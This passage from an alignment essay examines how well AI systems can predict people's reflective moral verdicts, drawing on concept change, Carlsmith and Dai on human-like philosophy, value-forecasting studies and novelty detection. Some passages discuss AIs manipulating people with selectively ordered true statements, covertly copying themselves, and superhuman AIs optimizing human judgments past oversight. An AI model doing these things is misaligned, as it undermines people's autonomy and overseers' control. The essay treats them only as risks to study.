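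People changed their minds about slavery while the word kept its meaning, whereas "gay" came to refer to something else. The method can't tell these two kinds of change apart, because a word's neighbours change in both cases, and Xie and colleagues leave the relation between the two to later research. Democracy may involve both, since a writer in 1800 who condemned it may have had mob rule in mind rather than elections and protected rights. The method also measures only change that has already happened, whereas other researchers have trained models on old text to see what those models predict.

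| Word | What changed | Is the old label still right? | Use of the old label for the later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | People's evaluation | No, where people accepted it | Misleading |
| Gay | What the word refers to | Yes, in the old sense | None, because it is about something else |
| Death | Two criteria came apart | Yes, for the old cases | None where the criteria disagree |

Changed verdicts about slavery are an example of the labelling gap. A change like the one in "gay" is easier to repair because anyone who knows the old sense can translate the label, and a language model that has read enough old books probably could too. Translation fails for "death" because the word, as people used it in 1940, did not single out either the heart criterion or the brain criterion.

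### Gaps in a concept and changes in the picture of the world

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that even careful definitions leave some possible cases unsettled, which he called open texture. In one of his examples, a creature that everyone takes for a cat grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't cover this, because nobody thought they needed to. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over ordinary piles of sand, and a stricter rule about the number of grains would fix that. People use "cat" in ordinary life without such hesitation, but any definition of it will still have gaps, because it can only exclude possibilities that its author has thought of.

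Agreement among the people who label an endorsement predictor's training data doesn't show that a concept is complete. Before the 1950s, doctors seldom disagreed about who was dead. A developer who measured agreement among labellers then would have found it almost perfect, and would have had no reason to give "dead" more attention than any other label.

Waismann's gaps appear when a strange new case turns up. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes a problem that can arise without a new case, when an AI adopts a better model of the world. An AI's goal may refer to things in its current model, such as people or souls. If the new model contains only particles or brain processes, the goal no longer refers to anything, and the AI can't make plans until someone or something translates the goal into the new model's terms.

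De Blanc's suggestion is to find the mapping between the two models under which they make the most similar predictions about the results of actions, and then carry the old values across:

> value of a new state = sum over old states of (how strongly the new state maps to the old state × value of the old state)

Suppose the old model has two states, "alive" with a value of 1 and "dead" with a value of 0. The new model adds a third, a patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped. If the mapping has to preserve predictions about whether the patient will ever wake up, the new state resembles "dead" and gets a value of 0. If it has to preserve predictions about whether the heart will be beating tomorrow, the state resembles "alive" and gets 1. Weighting both equally gives 0.5, which might satisfy nobody. Someone has to decide which predictions matter before the formula can produce a value,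 and people have disagreed about that decision since 1968.

### Carlsmith on how people extend concepts

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith argued that deciding how concepts apply to unfamiliar cases is a large part of what philosophy is for. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Philosophers propose an analysis of a concept, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and then test it on odd cases, such as someone who is right only by luck. When the analysis conflicts with people's intuitions, either can be revised, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith compares this to out-of-distribution generalization. Everyday practice supplies the training cases, and philosophy extends them to unfamiliar ones. This sometimes changes judgments about the familiar cases too, as when someone decides that eating meat was wrong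 all along.

Carlsmith then argues that there may be no objectively right way to extend a concept. For example, different value systems give different answers to whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and different ways of refining the concepts within a single value system may too. People may still want concepts extended in their own way, even if they can't describe that way and it depends on accidents of human psychology. This is why he writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. Teaching it to an AI may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

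He makes the same point about changes in our scientific picture of the world. After such a change, there may be no true answer to whether a concept still applies, and its application may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using it or to drop it. If that is right, the Harvard committee's proposal was neither a discovery nor a mistake, and predicting it would have meant predicting what people were inclined to do.

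Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to actually do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability eventually, since an AI that is better than humans at everything is better at this too. A superintelligence would know how people would extend their concept of death, but making it extend the concept that way when it acts is harder. He adds that people may need the capability earlier than it would arrive by default.

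A model that knows how people would extend a concept can still give a different answer if its training rewarded something else, such as agreement with hurried labellers. Better knowledge of people wouldn't correct that error. The claim that models will learn to predict people by default is less reassuring if the extension depends on choices people haven't made yet. Even a superintelligence in 1940 might have been able to give only probabilities for how later committees would define death. One of the Harvard committee's reasons was the risk of controversy over organs for transplant, and in 1940 no surgeon had yet transplanted a human heart.

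Carlsmith accepts that people differ in how they reason as well as in what they value, and he doesn't say whose philosophy an AI should follow. He regards this as the same question as whom an AI should be aligned with. He also doesn't think an AI has to match humans exactly. An AI might have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and a slightly inhuman way of extending it, and still be honest in the cases that matter. But small differences matter more in borderline cases, so an AI that has to decide important borderline cases needs to match humans more closely.

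### Manipulation, where people may be unable to check

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. He thinks people care a great deal about not being manipulated and would still care after reflection. If AIs systematically manipulated people, he would count it as an existential catastrophe. But nobody has a good account of what manipulation is. Brainwashing clearly qualifies, but emotional rhetoric is harder to judge. Highly capable AIs will also be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can.

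AI could split the concept of manipulation, much as the ventilator split the concept of death. Today, a persuader who wants to control what you conclude generally has to lie, flatter or leave something out. An AI might say only true and relevant things, yet choose their order and timing to steer you to a decision it can predict. Suppose 10,000 labelled conversations contain only human persuaders. A rule against misleading people and a rule against controlling their conclusions could both fit nearly all of the labels, so the labels would do little to settle whether the AI is manipulating you.

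An AI that isn't sure could ask. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may not work:

- The case may be too complicated for people to understand. His example is a superintelligence deciding whether an interaction involving a million bots and an elaborate data structure counts as manipulative.
- People may understand the case but have no time to answer.
- Asking may itself raise the question, as Armstrong also argues, because choosing how to describe the case may amount to choosing the answer.

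The third reason is that people may be able to understand a case only through the AI's explanation of it, which would leave nobody able to judge the case independently. This could happen even if the AI were in no hurry and people weren't slow. The Harvard committee faced a mild version of the problem, since doctors who wanted organs had an interest in how other doctors judged the patient. It recommended that no doctor involved in a later transplant take part in declaring the donor dead. That safeguard works because an independent doctor can examine the same patient.

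Carlsmith is willing to leave some difficult questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until better AIs can help with them. He doubts that manipulation can be left until then, because the AIs people would use to research it would already be able to manipulate them.

### How much depends on getting it right

Carlsmith also thinks that some earlier writing on alignment exaggerates the problem. Yudkowsky, for example, has argued that we couldn't build an AI that makes paperclips even if we tried, because strong optimization would drive it towards borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. If it tried to ask us what counts as one, the same thing would happen to its concepts of "ask" and "us". Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to survive as much optimization as a particular AI applies to it. An AI that avoids dishonesty while doing its work applies less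 optimization to the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. He concedes that the first kind can still cause trouble, because an AI that is forbidden to do one thing may look for the nearest thing that its rule doesn't cover.

He also points out that the worst behaviour is usually easy to classify. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognize that killing everyone, or secretly copying itself to other computers, is unacceptable. In many less extreme cases, an unsure AI can ask. People constantly make philosophical mistakes about what was dishonest or who counts as a person without ruining the future. Mistakes can be harmful, but he is most concerned about those that set us permanently on a wrong path.

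He also argues that borderline cases tend to matter less. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make it borderline also make it less important. This is plausible for computer simulations but doesn't hold for death. A brain-dead patient is a borderline case of life, yet whether the patient counts as alive determines whether a surgeon who removes the heart for a transplant is killing someone. Borderline cases matter whenever a law or a strong moral rule depends on the concept, and people have attached such rules to many of the concepts an AI would have to extend.

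The dispute over how to define death gives Carlsmith some support. Doctors have worked for decades with a definition that philosophers contest and that many patients don't strictly meet, and they have corrected their practice as problems emerged. A wrong label does limited damage if people can revise it and have time to do so.

In the comments on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai, who has written for years about the philosophical side of AI risk, says the essay underemphasizes the difficulties. He doubts that current tools can make up for feedback that is slow, expensive and without a trustworthy standard. He also doubts that human judgments are safe to rely on when a superhuman AI is optimizing for favorable ones. Scalable oversight, in which AIs help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, has seemed underwhelming so far, and philosophy may be an especially hard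 subject for it. An AI could also look competent at philosophy while missing important parts of it.

Dai's remaining objection is to the target itself. Philosophers disagree so much that many must be wrong, including about how to do philosophy. Developers would apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or reproduce the whole range of human traditions, errors included, and he finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith answers that "whose philosophy?" is the same question as "aligned to whom?", which identifies the choice but doesn't help anyone make it. Another commenter is wary of making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers think it is a poor method. If they are right, an AI trained to imitate it would inherit the mistake.

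A third commenter finds the essay's tone inconsistent. The commenter says it seems "absurdly dangerous" for superintelligent AIs to have to work out for themselves what counts as manipulation, and asks whether Carlsmith would prefer a pause in AI development but thinks one is impossible.

In an earlier discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai saw a significant chance that solving philosophical problems well enough for a good future would not be very hard, but he didn't think anyone should rely on it. His main worry about Carlsmith's plan is that AIs may become better than people at most things while their philosophy lags behind or becomes distorted, at a point when it is too late to stop. He later added that one narrow path would remain, in which the AIs themselves realize they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack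 this ability by default too, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.

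## Attempts to predict later judgments, from minutes to centuries

Researchers can check predictions of what people will think in a few minutes, weeks or years, though not after a century of reflection. They can also use old text to predict changes that have already happened. These tests show how often verdicts change and whether a model can predict which ones will, but they don't measure the labelling gap.

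### A few minutes

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to predict what people would conclude after several minutes of work. A careful judgment can take hours to collect, while websites already record quick ones by the million as clicks and likes. One of their examples is a student looking for video lectures. A lecture may look useful after thirty seconds but turn out to be full of errors, so the student would prefer the judgment of someone who had checked its sources. If quick judgments predict careful ones well enough, a developer could collect many quick judgments and only a few careful ones.

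More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two kinds of question. One kind required estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. The other asked whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true. Participants could search the web for these, and professional fact-checkers had supplied the correct answers.

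People gave every answer as a probability between 0 and 1. For the estimates, they had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 to revise it and a final 180 to revise it again. For the political statements, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A "slow" judgment therefore took at most about four minutes for an estimate and eight for a political statement.

The models had to predict a particular person's slow answer. Their score was the average squared error, so predicting 0.7 for someone who answered 0.9 gave a squared error of 0.04. In some runs, the researchers hid most of the slow answers from the models to imitate a developer who can collect only a few.

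| Method | Estimates, all slow answers available | Estimates, 3% available | Politics, all available | Politics, 3% available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Regression on people's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Told the truth, predicts that everyone is certain of it | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
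| Told the truth, predicts the average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The regression did best among the methods without access to the truth, but its typical error on the estimates was 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. With only 3% of the slow answers, it kept more than half of its advantage over that baseline, so the quick answers were useful.

The last two rows suggest that a very knowledgeable AI won't necessarily predict people well. A model that had every correct answer and predicted that people would reach it did much worse than one that always predicted 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong after their four or eight minutes. The correct answers improved predictions only when combined with information about how close people usually get to them.

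Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but the difference was smaller than they had hoped. The median participant answered only five questions, too few to distinguish real differences between people from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill at all. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the models of 2018 couldn't learn from the wording which questions were hard. Today's language models probably could, and they would also be able to answer many of the questions.

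A more serious limitation, as the researchers point out, is that the regression relied on people's answers to the same question, so it couldn't make predictions for a question nobody had answered. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the non-profit that ran the project with Oxford researchers, explains that the team had wanted a system that could detect when a question was unfamiliar, so that it could ask a person or choose an action known to be safe.

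In the data, people who started at 50% often moved a long way, while people who were confident after a few seconds seldom changed their answer. This pattern could be useful for moral questions, because a developer could ask labellers how sure they are and treat the unsure verdicts as the ones most likely to change. But this may not work over longer periods, when confident judgments can change too. In 1958 the Arkansas judges were quite sure that a person who was still breathing could not be dead.

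The questions were also factual, so more time generally brought people closer to a known answer. The researchers began a third task, in which machine learning researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few people volunteered.

### A few weeks

People can change their moral judgments without looking anything up. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes.

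Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each session and took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and patients each time so that people wouldn't recognize the repeated pairs. About 1,400 people started, and 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

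On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Two answers to the same pair conflict more often than these figures suggest. If someone picks patient A 80% of the time and B otherwise, at random, any two of their answers differ with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Even a model that has this person's probabilities exactly right, and so always predicts A, will be wrong 20% of the time.

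The researchers then trained models to predict each participant's choices. They ranked participants by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and by how similar their decision rules were from one session to the next. Each decision rule is a formula, fitted to one session's 60 answers, that weights each feature. Of the 404 people, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both. A small neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices made more errors for every group, and its error rates for the stable and unstable groups differed by five points. Errors for the unstable group also tended to grow with time since training.

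A developer would want the model to follow people who had reconsidered and to ignore people who were tired. Keswani and colleagues looked for this difference in how the decision rules changed:

- About half of the participants had fairly consistent answers, and they relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.
- Another 55 kept much the same complicated rule throughout but applied it inconsistently.
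- The 153 least stable participants kept changing how much each feature counted. They also answered faster than the 55, which suggests less thought.

Each pattern has more than one explanation. People who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they care about, or they may be bored and looking for a shortcut. The researchers consider both explanations plausible and conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed.

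They do argue that the changes were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on difficult pairs and when they took longer to decide. I find this unconvincing, because someone with fixed priorities and a little random error would also change their answer most often on close calls, which take longer too.

The order of the answers would be more informative than a count. Suppose a pair comes up ten times. One person picks A the first four times and B the last six, while another picks A four times and B six times in no particular order. Both get a consistency score of 60%, but only the first looks like someone who changed their mind. Even that person may have just adopted a shortcut partway through, so it would help to ask people for their reasons, as the researchers recommend.

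Participants also didn't necessarily spend the two weeks between the first and last session thinking about their judgments. The study gave them no arguments to consider, and they were members of the public judging imaginary patients. It mostly shows how unstable the labels are before people reflect.

### Deliberation events

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing papers with balanced arguments, bring them together for a few days to discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again.

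Opinions can change a lot in a few days. America in One Room gathered about 500 American voters in Texas in 2019, and by the end, support among Republicans for some of the strictest immigration proposals had roughly halved. A model trained on the first survey would have badly mispredicted their answers to the second, even though the same people answered the same questions both times.

Such events would be a natural way to test a simulated mini-public of the kind Leike proposed. A model would be given the first survey and the briefing papers and would forecast the results of the second survey. It should beat both the forecast that nobody changes their mind and the forecast that opinions move as much as they did at earlier events. The event would have to take place after the model's training data ends, since newspapers report the results and the data could otherwise include them.

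The test should also score predictions about individuals. If 20% of participants switch from yes to no and another 20% switch from no to yes, the totals stay the same. A model that predicts no change would then get a perfect score on the totals but be wrong about 40% of participants. Even a good forecast would only cover a few days of discussion, guided by whoever wrote the briefing papers.

### A few years

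The General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972, so researchers can compare forecasts with what people later said. In the draft paper *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, a language model predicted how answers would change on 16 questions about topics such as premarital sex, the death penalty and trust in other people. It got the direction right on 15, and language models also did better than standard ways of extending a trend.

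The later results may have been in the models' training data, so the paper also tests GPT-4o on a survey conducted after its training data ended. The training data ended in October 2023, and the next survey ran from April to December 2024. GPT-4o predicted that 69% of Americans would call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", with a 90% chance that the figure would be between 66% and 72%. The actual figure was 54.7%. The model had predicted that acceptance would keep rising, as it had for decades, but it fell, especially among Republicans and young adults.

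An error of 14 points on one question doesn't show that such forecasts are hopeless. But the narrow range is worrying, because a developer who relied on it would have thought a figure below 60% almost impossible.

The paper responds that short-term swings matter little for alignment. Political campaigns cause some of them, and changes in how interviewers carry out the survey may cause others. On this view, what matters is where people's values would settle if they had more information and less to fear from scarcity. That is much closer to reflective endorsement, but it also means the next survey can't show whether the forecast was right.

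### Nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the test that covers the longest period. They want AI systems to learn how moral views have changed, to avoid locking in today's moral mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, almost all in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, on that century's text. They use the resulting 18 models as stand-ins for the people of the past.

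To compare the models' values, the researchers asked them roughly 5,100 questions. Some are dilemmas, such as whether to lie to a professor about a missed assignment, and others concern loyalty, authority or the origin of the universe. The researchers turned each model's answers into a profile of 19 numbers. The similarity of two profiles is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions and lower otherwise.

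An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from the answers of each century's model. There are three tasks:

- In the *follow* task, the AI should match the values of the century it has reached. A perfect score is 8.
- In the *predict* task, it gets more credit for resembling later centuries. An AI that matched the 21st century perfectly from the start would get the full 45, even if it resembled no earlier century.
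- In the *coevolve* task, the simulated people also learn from the AI. The score, again out of 45, measures how close they come to the values that later centuries actually had.

The researchers compared copying with extrapolation. Copying means training the AI on the current century's preferences. Extrapolation means extending the trend from past centuries and training on the result. They combined each with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's preferences without first building a separate model to score its answers. These are the results for DPO when each century's training built on the last:

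| Method | Follow (out of 8) | Predict (out of 45) | Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy current values | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Simple extrapolation | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| More complex extrapolation | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The method that does not try to predict later values scored highest at anticipating them. Extrapolation raised the best RLHF score from 23.3 to 29.5, which is still below every DPO score. It also helped in the coevolve task. Some RLHF runs damaged the models so badly that they could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

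The simple method's lack of success isn't surprising, because it can never predict that people will reverse a verdict. It treats each preference as +1 or −1 and extends a straight line through the last two centuries. If people preferred −1 in the last century and prefer +1 now, the forecast for the next is +3, a stronger preference for the current answer. If they preferred +1 both times, the forecast is +1. The forecast always has the same sign as the current value, so the method can only put more weight on verdicts that have changed recently.

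The scores are also hard to interpret. If every number in a profile is a probability, even unrelated profiles will look alike. Two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average similarity of about 0.75. The published results don't include an AI that learned nothing from the simulated people, so we can't tell how much of the 31.7 reflects learning.

The stand-ins may also be too similar to one another. In the first set of models, the profiles for basic moral concerns such as harm and fairness barely differed between the 13th century and the 21st. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been stable, but they also say that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical values. The profiles would look much the same if the extra training did little to change Llama 3.

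Qiu and colleagues also point out that a trend can show that people care more and more about something, but it can't produce a new moral concept, even with better data. They think new concepts have been a main cause of moral progress, and they suggest having AI systems do moral philosophy as well as learn from history.

### Models that have read only old text

Some researchers have trained models from scratch without any modern text. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare an ordinary language model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and can't forget the war that followed. Prompting can't remove an ordinary model's knowledge of later events, and further training on old books doesn't reliably remove it either.

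A team at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on text from before a cutoff year. According to daily.dev, each model has four billion parameters, the training data totals 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the cutoff is 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. The team reports that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period more reliably than modern models do when role-playing.

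Talkie-1930 is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, but still small by today's standards. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

Researchers have begun to test what a language model trained only on text up to 1930 predicts about the future. They measured how improbable the wording of almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked the model about the future directly, its answers treated a second world war as unlikely and described 2026 as a world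 of steamships and penny novels.

Nobody seems to have tested whether Talkie or Ranke-4B can predict later moral views. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared Talkie's position on eight moral questions with the earliest Gallup polls on the same subjects, from 1936 to 1969, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five. This comparison was part of the preparation for an experiment in which 240 people talked to either Talkie or the modern GPT-5.5. The experiment found that encountering the views of 1930 weakened the common belief that people used to be more moral.

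Matching five of eight is weak evidence that Talkie represents even its own period, since coin tosses would match at least that many about 36% of the time. It is no evidence about prediction, because Talkie gave its own verdicts and was not asked what people would think in 1950.

There would be many changes in moral opinion to predict. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to 10 of the experiment's 12 questions, which covered topics including contraception, interracial marriage and married women's paid work. This overstates how much moral opinion has changed in general, because the researchers chose some of the questions for how far opinion on them had moved.

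A proper test could use the different end dates of the Ranke models. Researchers could have the 1913 model predict which verdicts people would give up by 1946, then compare its predictions with the 1946 model's verdicts. Yakura and colleagues suggest something closer to reflective endorsement, though for a different purpose. Researchers would train a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and hold back the later ones. If the model could predict where that person changed their mind, and why, it would have predicted some actual reflection.

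### Later verdicts may not be better considered

Even a perfect forecast of later opinion could miss what people would endorse on reflection. Suppose a society changed its mind about a random 20 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions every century, for no reason. People today would find that their ancestors agreed with them on 80 questions a century ago, about 68 two centuries ago and about 61 three centuries ago. History would look like steady progress towards the views they happen to hold. People a century from now would see the same apparent progress towards their own, different views.

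The predict task in *ProgressGym* doesn't distinguish this society from one that is learning. A model scores highest by resembling whatever values came last, so the scoring treats later values as better. *ProgressGym* nevertheless calls its approach value-neutral, on the grounds that it makes no assumption about the direction of progress.

People have often changed their moral views because of arguments, or because they learned how others lived, and to that extent later verdicts are some evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. But people have also changed their views because of wars, laws and new technology. A shift over a century need not involve anyone changing their mind, since nearly everyone who held the old view has died and a later poll would measure people who grew up around different opinions.

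This makes both success and failure hard to interpret. A model might fail to predict the opinions of 1950 because it didn't predict the war, though the war may have no bearing on what the people of 1930 would have concluded with more reflection. Another model might succeed because it accurately predicts which groups will grow richer or have more children, which wouldn't help it predict what people would conclude on reflection.

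### How modern knowledge gets into the test

A historical test is fair only if the model's training data doesn't reveal how things turned out. *ProgressGym* can't guarantee this, because Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before any of the historical collection. When a user asks its 13th-century model about God and the King, the answer begins with God's sovereignty over all creation but then says that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like an encyclopedia than someone from the 13th century.

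The old texts also contain modern material. One sample dated 1269 opens with a transcriber's note about how the digital edition marks italics. The researchers had a modern language model clean up the texts and translate older English into modern English.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well modern models can imitate the writing of an earlier period. Giving a model examples of old prose wasn't enough. Training it further on old prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers, which is a reason for caution about using one model to check another. They tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation of the past may need a model trained on old text from the beginning.

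Training a model from scratch on old text reduces leakage of later information but doesn't eliminate it. Talkie's makers filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A smaller version correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. Old books can carry modern introductions or footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date.

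Scanning old texts also introduces errors. Modern AI systems read old print accurately but sometimes insert modern facts. Older software doesn't insert facts, but it garbles so much text that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raise this to about 70%.

Modern models also helped train Talkie to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well its answers followed instructions, and they trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They say that this inevitably influenced its behaviour. One version answered in lists after training, as modern websites often do. If the judge also gave higher scores to answers that seemed reasonable by its own standards, Talkie's moral views could have moved towards those of 2026 even if the training text contained no modern facts, and a search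 for anachronisms wouldn't detect the change. A researcher might then credit Talkie with anticipating later opinion when it had learned that opinion from Claude. Researchers could avoid this by using the model before its conversational training, and Levine and colleagues hope that models trained on old text will eventually be good enough to do the judging.

The people who design the test also know how history went. If they ask only about subjects on which opinion later changed, a model that always predicts change will score well. The test would also have to include many judgments that people have kept, and ideally someone who didn't know the outcomes would choose the questions. That would have been easy in 1930, but today researchers can do it only for judgments that people haven't made yet, as in the forecast of the 2024 survey, and they have to wait for the answers.

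## Ways to detect or reduce the error

Developers can't wait a century to learn which of a predictor's answers people would reject, so they need ways to catch or avoid errors now. Suppose an endorsement predictor judges 100 cases:

- On 80 familiar cases, reflection would confirm today's verdict.
- On another 10 familiar cases, such as the kind remark about the haircut, reflection would overturn it.
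- The remaining 10, such as the carer's lie, are unlike anything in the training data. Reflection would confirm what people would say about them today, but nobody has asked.

If the predictor copies today's verdicts perfectly on familiar cases and gets half of the unfamiliar ones wrong, it is wrong about 15 reflective verdicts.

### Declining to answer unfamiliar cases

A novelty detector scores each new case by how much it differs from the training data. When the score is high enough, the predictor abstains, and the system refers the case to a person or chooses an action that is easy to undo. For example, a detector might flag nine out of ten unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones.

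| Kind of case | Number | Flagged, on average | Wrong answers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, reflection confirms the verdict | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Familiar, reflection overturns the verdict | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 9 | 0.5 |

The predictor now answers about 86 cases and is wrong on 10 of them, or 12%, down from 15%. If the company instead measures errors against today's verdicts, the rate falls from 5% to about 0.6%. The detector would seem to have solved the problem, because nothing in an ordinary haircut story would trigger a flag.

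Real detectors often do much worse than nine out of ten. Many use the internal features of a model trained for another task, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this can't work reliably. They trained a model to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector rated a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two were similar.

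A predictor trained only on white lies may have the same problem with the story about the dead husband, because it never needed to learn whether a listener can remember a lie.

In tests on a large image collection, Li and colleagues improved one common detector of unfamiliar images by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the features that best separated those images from familiar ones. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding other kinds. Larger models and more data didn't remove the basic problem.

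Other detectors flag cases where the model has low confidence in its answer. Li and colleagues object that a familiar case can be a close call, and that a model can give a wrong answer to a new case with high confidence. They are right that low confidence is an unreliable sign of novelty, but it may be a useful sign of the labelling gap. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, people who were unsure at first changed their answers most. If reflection mostly overturns close calls, a detector that flags low confidence would catch some of the ten familiar cases that a perfect novelty detector misses. It would still miss any verdict that nearly everyone gives confidently today and would later reject.

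Some detectors are designed to ignore harmless novelty. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests one on 14 datasets, using models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector raised fewer false alarms than detectors that ignore the labels, though large harmless changes could still set it off. This is a small step towards the detector Armstrong wants, which would react only to novelty that affects people's values. But "harmful" here means that the model becomes less accurate, and researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the right answers.

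Novelty detection can also help with concept change if the new kind of case looks different from the training data. A detector trained on medical records from 1940 might well have flagged a later patient on a ventilator, if the patient's record mentioned the machine. An AI that steers someone using only true statements would be harder to detect, because each statement could also appear in an honest conversation. Developers should also check which kind of "concept shift" a method handles, because the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term both for a changed relation between cases and labels and for the arrival of new categories. A method that recognizes new categories won't detect that people would change their verdict on a familiar kind of case.

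### Labels from people who have deliberated

Training on better verdicts is a more direct way to narrow the labelling gap. A company could give people a day with each story instead of half a minute, show them the best arguments on each side, and have them discuss it with others. Leike's simulated mini-public relies on records of such deliberation.

Having people deliberate before they judge narrows the gap only as far as their deliberation goes, and it may also move some verdicts the wrong way. Suppose long reflection would overturn 100 of 1,000 present verdicts, and a day of deliberation overturns 40. Long reflection would uphold 30 of those changes and reverse the other 10. The gap therefore falls from 100 verdicts to 80 (100 − 30 + 10), and the company can't tell which 10 of the 40 changes are mistakes.

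The company could learn more by varying how long people deliberate. If 40 verdicts changed in the first day, another 10 in the next month and 3 in the following year, that would be some evidence that the verdicts were settling. If they kept changing at the same rate, the company would know that its labels were far from final. Even settled verdicts may change again when someone thinks of a new argument, and people who spend a year in the same discussion group may settle on whatever that group finds persuasive.

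Deliberated labels are expensive, but a company may not need many. Evans and colleagues found that quick answers stayed useful even when slow ones were scarce. A company could collect a million quick verdicts and a few thousand deliberated ones, then train a model to predict how deliberation changes the quick verdicts. It could also use the changed verdicts to train filters like those in weak-to-strong research.

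Spending the extra time on cases where labellers disagree would probably find the most changes per dollar, but it would miss errors that everyone shares. The company should therefore spend some of the budget on cases chosen at random, including ones that seem too obvious to discuss.

### Training on a wider range of cases

Seth Herd, who worked for about two decades in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain, argues for more varied training data in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026). He thinks the usual division into cases inside and outside the training distribution is too crude, because it matters how far outside a case is and in what way. He pictures the training data as an island and uses a model that recognizes forks to explain the different kinds of water around and within it:

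- A new fork of a familiar design is near the edge of the island, where most tests of AI models take place.
- If the training forks have three or five prongs, a fork with four is in a lake. It has training cases on every side but none close by.
- If the training forks have three to five prongs, a fork with two or six is in a bay. It is familiar in material, shape and lighting but outside the range in one important respect.
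- A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea. Herd puts training a chatbot and hoping that it will know how to run the world in roughly the same place.

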